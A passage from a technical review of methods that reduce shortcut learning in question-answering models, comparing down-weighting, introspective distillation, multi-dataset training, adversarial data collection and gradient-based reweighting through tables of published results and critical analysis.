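| Test questions | Single-dataset model | Five datasets, ordinary | Five datasets, Mb-WL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
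| NewsQA | 50.3 | 46.0 | 49.4 | +3.4 |
| SQuAD | 79.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 | +2.4 |
| Natural Questions | 63.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | +0.7 |
| HotpotQA | 55.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 | +0.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.2 | 63.7 | 62.5 | −1.2 |

The two largest gains are on NewsQA and SQuAD, the datasets where the single-dataset model beat the ordinary five-dataset model. The only loss is on TriviaQA, where the single-dataset model was furthest behind. NewsQA and SQuAD also have the fewest examples that all four bias models solve, so down-weighting can hardly explain their gains. Instead, the student's accuracy on each dataset seems to have moved towards that of its single-dataset teacher.

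Debiased focal loss does not fit this explanation, because it raised the five-dataset average by 1.20 points, apparently without a teacher. Wu and colleagues do not give its scores for each dataset, so it is unclear whether its gains were on the same datasets.

### Blending two teachers

*Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021) introduces introspective distillation, a method meant to recover in-domain accuracy without bringing back the shortcut. It starts from a model trained with a method such as the learned-mixin and uses it as two teachers. The in-domain teacher includes the bias model in its prediction, and the debiased teacher leaves it out.

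For each training example, let *L*<sub>in</sub> and *L*<sub>deb</sub> be the two teachers' losses on the correct answer. The weight on in-domain knowledge is

*w* = *L*<sub>in</sub> / (*L*<sub>in</sub> + *L*<sub>deb</sub>)

and the student's target is

*w* × (correct label) + (1 − *w*) × (debiased teacher's probabilities).

The correct label replaces the in-domain teacher's probabilities because the label is more accurate. The student therefore learns mostly from the debiased teacher when the shortcut makes an example easy, and mostly from the label when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

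In the earlier three-candidate example, the debiased teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60. When the shortcut is right, the in-domain teacher gives it 0.92, so *w* is 0.14 and the target for the correct answer is 0.66. When the shortcut is wrong, the in-domain teacher gives it 0.19, so *w* is 0.76 and the target rises to 0.91. Both targets still train the student to choose the correct answer.

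For extractive question answering, Niu and Zhang used a stricter version in which *w* is either 0 or 1. They trained on the SQuAD examples whose answers are in the first sentence and used the learned-mixin for the teachers. The table gives exact match (EM) on development questions. XLNet depended less on position to begin with.

| Model and training method | First-sentence answers | Other answers |
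|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 77.9 | 11.0 |
| BERT, learned-mixin | 77.2 | 71.3 |
| BERT, introspective distillation | 79.2 | 72.1 |
| XLNet, ordinary | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| XLNet, learned-mixin | 78.3 | 61.0 |
| XLNet, introspective distillation | 81.1 | 61.5 |

The new method beat ordinary training on first-sentence answers by 1.3 points for BERT and 1.4 for XLNet, while keeping all of the learned-mixin's gain on the other questions. With 3,637 first-sentence questions, each difference has a standard error of up to 1 point, so neither is convincing alone. When BERT was trained on all of SQuAD, the three methods scored about the same (81.3, 81.1 and 81.4).

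Niu and Zhang did not report a plain distillation control on SQuAD, but they tested the parts of the method separately on questions about images. In this table, the original test set is VQA v2, and the shifted test set reverses the most common answers.

| Training method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 | 39.8 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Student of the debiased teacher only | 59.1 | 52.9 |
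| Introspective distillation | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| Equal average of the two teachers, no student | 63.3 | 40.7 |

Distilling the debiased teacher recovered 2.7 of the 7.1 points lost on the original test set and slightly improved accuracy on the shifted one. Blending in the correct labels recovered another 3.0 points but lowered accuracy on the shifted set by 1.6 points. Averaging the two teachers' predictions recovered almost all of the lost accuracy but eliminated nearly all of the robustness, much as adding the bias model back did on MNLI.

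### Is the trade-off inherent?

Part of the trade-off is unavoidable. If a shortcut carries information about the answer that the model cannot get from the rest of the input, ignoring the shortcut lowers the best possible in-domain score. The synthetic tokens added 4.6 to 9.0 points to in-domain scores. A model with better reading comprehension would lose less by ignoring them, because it could answer more questions from the rest of the input.

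In extractive question answering, the unavoidable part of the in-domain drop is probably small for pre-trained models, because the passage contains the answer and BERT can usually find it without the shortcut. Even when every training answer was in the first sentence, the learned-mixin method lowered BERT's exact match (EM) score by less than a point on questions whose answers were in the first sentence.

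Larger losses often depend on how researchers trained the model. Ko and colleagues found that the learned-mixin lowered XLNet's exact match (EM) score by 10.2 points on questions answered in the first sentence. When Niu and Zhang reran the experiment with the released code, the score fell by only 1.3 points, but their model also did worse on the other questions, scoring 61.0 EM compared with 64.6 for Ko and colleagues' model.

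Milder weighting also tends to lower in-domain accuracy less. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, down-weighting lowered SNLI accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 test examples. The model's agreement with the bias model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, so its behaviour changed little too.

The trade-off also appears in recent work on other tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the training data of reward models, which score a language model's responses. One version gained 14.2 points on the hard part of a bias-sensitive test and lost 1.4 on a general benchmark, but it did much worse on a test of whether a model refuses too often. A version with more detailed targets avoided that problem, but it gained less on the hard part of the bias-sensitive test (10.2 points) and lost more on the general benchmark (4.3 points).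 The general benchmark is not a held-out sample of the training data, so losses on it are only loosely comparable to in-domain losses.

Distillation may hide a loss from down-weighting, so a higher in-domain score does not prove that a method has avoided the trade-off. A student trained by plain distillation is a fairer baseline than an ordinarily trained model. On MNLI, Utama and colleagues report 84.3% for ordinary training, 84.6% for plain distillation and 84.3% for confidence regularisation. Compared with plain distillation, debiasing against word overlap lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs.

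## How does down-weighting compare with larger models, more domains and different data?

Down-weighting raises accuracy on unseen datasets less than better pre-training or more varied training data does, but it requires neither. It still added about a point when Wu and colleagues combined it with training on five datasets.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, fine-tuned large models on newly written questions and used the same six test datasets, which allows a rough comparison. The first three rows of the table are Wu and colleagues' results with BERT-base, and the first shows their largest debiasing gain. The last row averages ten runs using 11,300 of the new questions.

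| Change | Average EM before | Average EM after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mb-CR instead of ordinary training on Natural Questions | 34.0 | 36.4 | +2.4 |
| Training on SQuAD instead of Natural Questions | 34.0 | 38.2 | +4.2 |
| Training on five datasets instead of SQuAD alone | 38.2 | 44.1 | +5.9 |
| RoBERTa-large instead of BERT-large | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.0 |

Even the choice of a single training dataset mattered more than debiasing. An ordinary model trained on SQuAD beat the best debiased model trained on Natural Questions, although SQuAD has 17% fewer examples.

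### More training datasets

Training on all five datasets instead of SQuAD alone raised EM on every test set, by between 1.7 points (BioASQ) and 12.0 points (DROP). The five-dataset model also beat the best single-dataset model on each test set. On DROP, for example, it scored 29.3 EM, compared with at most 19.7 for any model trained on one dataset.

However, the five datasets contain 399,435 examples, 4.6 times as many as SQuAD. Wu and colleagues trained for two epochs on each, so the five-dataset run also had far more updates. Their results therefore cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of quantity. Training on 87,000 examples drawn from all five datasets would separate them.

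Wu and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to learn a shortcut when the training datasets contain it to different degrees. They did not measure how much their models relied on shortcuts, and mixing datasets would do little to stop a model from learning a shortcut that all the datasets share.

### Better pre-training and larger models

RoBERTa-large and BERT-large are about the same size, but RoBERTa was pre-trained on much more text. After fine-tuning on the same questions, RoBERTa scored 6.2 to 9.8 points higher on each of the six datasets. It also scored 5.8 points higher on held-out questions from the training source, so it was better in general.

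Shortcut reliance changed much less. Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned several pre-trained models on SQuAD, and reliance fell most with RoBERTa-large, by an average of 1.2 points across the seven shortcuts. More pre-training data also seemed to reduce reliance, though not for every shortcut. T5, which writes its answer instead of marking a span, had the best out-of-domain scores but relied on shortcuts no less than the other models.

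*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Models that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on the other datasets by a predictable amount, so the paper measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-domain score exceeds the score predicted from its SQuAD result.

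Suppose fine-tuned models that score 85 F1 on SQuAD usually average 55 on out-of-domain datasets, and those that score 90 usually average 60. A model that scores 85 on SQuAD and averages 60 out of domain has an effective robustness of 5 points, while one that scores 90 and averages 60 has none, because 60 is the usual average for its SQuAD score.

Model size and architecture had little effect on effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. Larger models can still have higher out-of-domain accuracy, since their accuracy on SQuAD is also higher. Two methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not raise effective robustness either. Both use adversarial training and neither down-weights biased examples, so this is only indirect evidence about debiasing.

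The multi-bias weighting methods Mb-WL and Mb-CR raised in-domain EM on Natural Questions by 1.2 and 1.3 points. Awadalla and colleagues found that in-domain and out-of-domain scores are close to linearly related on a log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). As a rough estimate, if both scores rose by the same amount on that scale, out-of-domain EM would also increase by about 1.2 and 1.3 points. That would account for about 70% of Mb-WL's out-of-domain gain and just over half of Mb-CR's. The true slope for these models is unknown, but much of the gain could come from training a slightly better model.

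Training on more datasets lowered EM on held-out SQuAD questions by 1.7 points but raised the out-of-domain average by 5.9, so better performance on SQuAD cannot explain the out-of-domain gain.

### Questions written to fool a model

Another remedy is to collect training questions that models are less likely to answer correctly by using shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that a model answered incorrectly, with BERT-large as the model for one group and ELECTRA-large for the other. The third group wrote questions without a model. All three used the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

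The table gives the average EM on Wu and colleagues' six test datasets. The three training sets are the same size and have the same number of questions per passage. The adversarial questions come from the group that tried to fool BERT.

| Training questions | BERT-large | ELECTRA-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.7 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial, random sample | 28.8 | 33.7 | 41.3 |
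| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 23.1 | 29.1 | 37.0 |

Training only on the questions that BERT answered incorrectly gave the lowest average for all three models. A random sample of adversarial questions gave higher averages, and RoBERTa's was slightly higher than with standard questions. That advantage came from DROP, another adversarially collected dataset. Without DROP, RoBERTa averaged 44.0 with standard questions and 41.9 with the random adversarial sample.

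Adversarial training questions helped more on other adversarial tests. On the three parts of AdversarialQA, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on standard questions. Down-weighting shows a similar pattern, with larger gains on challenge sets than on ordinary datasets.

The last two rows of the table also give a rough test of removing easy examples. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average by 4.3 to 5.7 points compared with a random sample of questions from the same group. This may be partly because the selection changes the mix of questions. "When" questions made up 148 of the 1,130 standard questions in the development set, 103 of the random adversarial ones and only 50 of those that fooled BERT. The selection may also contain more mislabelled questions, since these are more likely to appear to fool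 a model. The test is rough because BERT-large is much stronger than a bias model, so keeping only the questions that fooled it discards many that require real reading.

Adversarial data can still reduce shortcut reliance. Mikula and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large models trained on different datasets. Only training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance on every shortcut that affected the SQuAD-trained model more than it affected people. Kaushik and colleagues used different training questions, so the two results do not conflict. Together, they may be another case in which relying less on known shortcuts does not raise accuracy on ordinary unseen datasets.

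### What the remedies cost

Simple weighting adds little to training time once a bias model exists. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, ordinary and weighted training each took about three hours on one graphics card for all of SNLI. Computing each weight requires only one pass of the example through the bias model.

Mikula and colleagues report that other methods took longer to converge than ordinary fine-tuning, about four times as long for confidence regularisation and 3.5 times for the learned-mixin. The exact ratios are uncertain, because their step counts suggest two to three times for confidence regularisation and at least six times for the learned-mixin. Tuning the settings for each shortcut takes more time still.

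Using one graphics card, Wu and colleagues trained on one dataset in about 3 hours and on five datasets in about 15. Multi-bias weighting on one dataset requires training a teacher and four bias models in addition to the main model. If three of those bias models are full-size BERTs, the total could also approach 15 hours, since training two copies of a bias model on half the data each takes about as long as one full run. Adding datasets may therefore take no more computing time than debiasing one, provided that suitable datasets already exist.

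Collecting new datasets is much more expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' study cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilot studies and the standard questions used for comparison. Down-weighting is most attractive when a specialised field has only one dataset and nobody can afford another.

### From fine-tuned readers to current language models

Developers now often prompt a language model with instructions or a few examples instead of fine-tuning it on a span-extraction dataset, so there may be no biased fine-tuning examples to down-weight. Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models had higher effective robustness than fine-tuned ones. The best model they prompted with examples matched the out-of-domain score of the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring over 10 points lower on SQuAD.

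Fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. As Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches patterns specific to one dataset, although they did not measure shortcuts directly.

A model can rely on SQuAD's shortcuts even if it was not trained on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues tested T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, and Flan-T5, whose training covered more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD. T0 relied on the shortcuts more than models fine-tuned on SQuAD did, while Flan-T5's reliance was close to the human level. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show which part of Flan-T5's training helped.

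Researchers still use reweighting to train language models, but often for other purposes. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes weights for individual examples from weights for whole domains, such as news or code. Domain weights are closer to multi-domain training than to down-weighting biased examples, because they control how much the model learns from each source, regardless of how easy each example is.

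*DataFlex* (2026) points out that weighting individual examples takes more computation as models and datasets grow. It cites one method that gives more weight to examples with a higher loss, without needing a separate bias model. This would reduce the influence of easy examples, but it could also increase the influence of mislabelled ones.

Computing the weights with a smaller model could save money. *Patterning in Practice* used weights from a 9-billion-parameter reward model to train a 27-billion-parameter one, and concludes that such changes to the training data can carry over to larger models. However, its experiment did not involve question answering. Wang and Lee's recent test on extractive question answering used ELECTRA-small, so it does not show whether the benefits hold for larger models.

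### Using gradients to find shortcut examples

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose a method that needs no separate bias model. It requires a small validation set in which the shortcut does not determine the answers. The method first calculates the average gradient on this set, which shows how to change the model to improve it there. It then computes two numbers for each training example:

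- Alignment, *A*, is the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the validation gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
- Answer concentration, *R*, is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it.

With the researchers' settings, the shortcut score and weight are

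*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5)

weight = e<sup>−3*S*</sup>

For example, if *A* is −0.1 and *R* is 0.8, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the weight is 0.12. An example with *A* above 0.3 and *R* below 0.5 keeps its full weight. In extractive question answering, the output contains no reasoning, so *R* would be 1 for all examples and only *A* could vary between them.

The method also changes the direction of some gradients, which the researchers call gradient surgery. If *R* is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. If *A* is below 0.3, it removes the component of the example's gradient **g** along the validation gradient **v**:

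**g**′ = **g** − (**g**·**v** / **v**·**v**) **v**

This makes sense when *A* is negative, because it removes the part of the update that would make the model worse on the validation set. But when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes a part that would have helped.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks with a 3.2-million-parameter model. One task is to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether *a* is at least 5. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule. The table gives average accuracy across the tasks.

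| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Focal loss | 68.2 | 18.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 69.0 | 19.4 |
| Removing confidently solved examples | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Removing examples judged harmful by influence functions | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| Gradient-based weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
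| Gradient-based weights and surgery | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The example weights alone raised accuracy by 20.7 points when the shortcut was wrong, but removing confidently solved examples did better. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the main model finds easy, and Learning from Failure did not help. The combined method did far better than all the others.

That result is hard to apply to ordinary datasets. The 500 validation examples all follow the true rule, so they contain information that someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have. No baseline trains directly on those examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradient calculations add anything. If the shortcut rule also sets the labels in 70% of the training data, some labels are wrong, such as 6 + 1 being labeled "at least 10". The method would then partly be detecting label errors, whereas biased examples in question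 answering usually have correct answers.

The study does not measure in-domain accuracy in the usual sense, because none of its test questions follow the shortcut rule as the training data does. The results may also be unstable. When the shortcut is wrong, the same settings give 74.2% accuracy in the researchers' search over settings but 87.9% in the main results, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

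Training with the method took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, even though the validation gradient was recalculated only every five steps. Calculating a separate gradient for each example would be much more demanding for a model with billions of parameters.

### Shortcuts in preference training and reinforcement learning

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) changes the training comparisons instead of the example weights. For each question, GPT-4o writes one sound line of reasoning and one that uses a shortcut, and the model learns to prefer the sound one by a fixed margin. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat trained this way reached 95.9% on HANS, compared with 57.9% under direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on such pairs.

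But HANS was also a source of the training data, so it was not an unseen dataset. On two tests of stereotypes outside the training data, the method scored 67.2% on StereoSet and 49.6% on WinoBias, compared with 64.0% and 50.7% for the best competing methods. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method only tied the best competitor on both tests. Feng and colleagues did not compare the method with down-weighting.

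Reinforcement learning can also strengthen shortcuts. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* examines GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. A model could solve 74% of the training questions about colliding objects while ignoring the condition, such as "without the yellow ball". After training on 1,000 questions, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions where the condition matters fell from 73.9% to 63.1%.

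GRPO already ignores some easy questions. If every sampled answer receives the same reward, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. This did not prevent the loss, perhaps because the model learned the shortcut from questions that it at first answered correctly only sometimes.

The proposed remedy adds a reward for answering differently from a fixed bias model. The researchers compared this with pulling the main model towards the bias model, and with pushing it away from VideoRFT, an ordinary video model. They tested on collision questions and on MMVU, a separate benchmark that requires expert knowledge.

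| Training method | Collision questions | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Pull towards the bias model | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Push away from VideoRFT | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Push away from the bias model | 79.1 | 56.8 |

Pulling the model towards the shortcut still produced 9.4 of the 14.2 points gained on collision questions, so most of that gain must have a cause other than pushing the model away from the shortcut. The MMVU results fit the intended explanation better, because only pushing away from the bias model produced a gain of more than about one point.

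The benefit seems smaller in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the method scored 65.0% on MVBench, a general video benchmark, compared with 63.8% for the best competing model in the study. On TempCompass, another general video benchmark, it tied at 73.7%. The researchers attribute this to larger models being less prone to shortcuts, but they did not report results for a plain GRPO model of that size trained on the same data.
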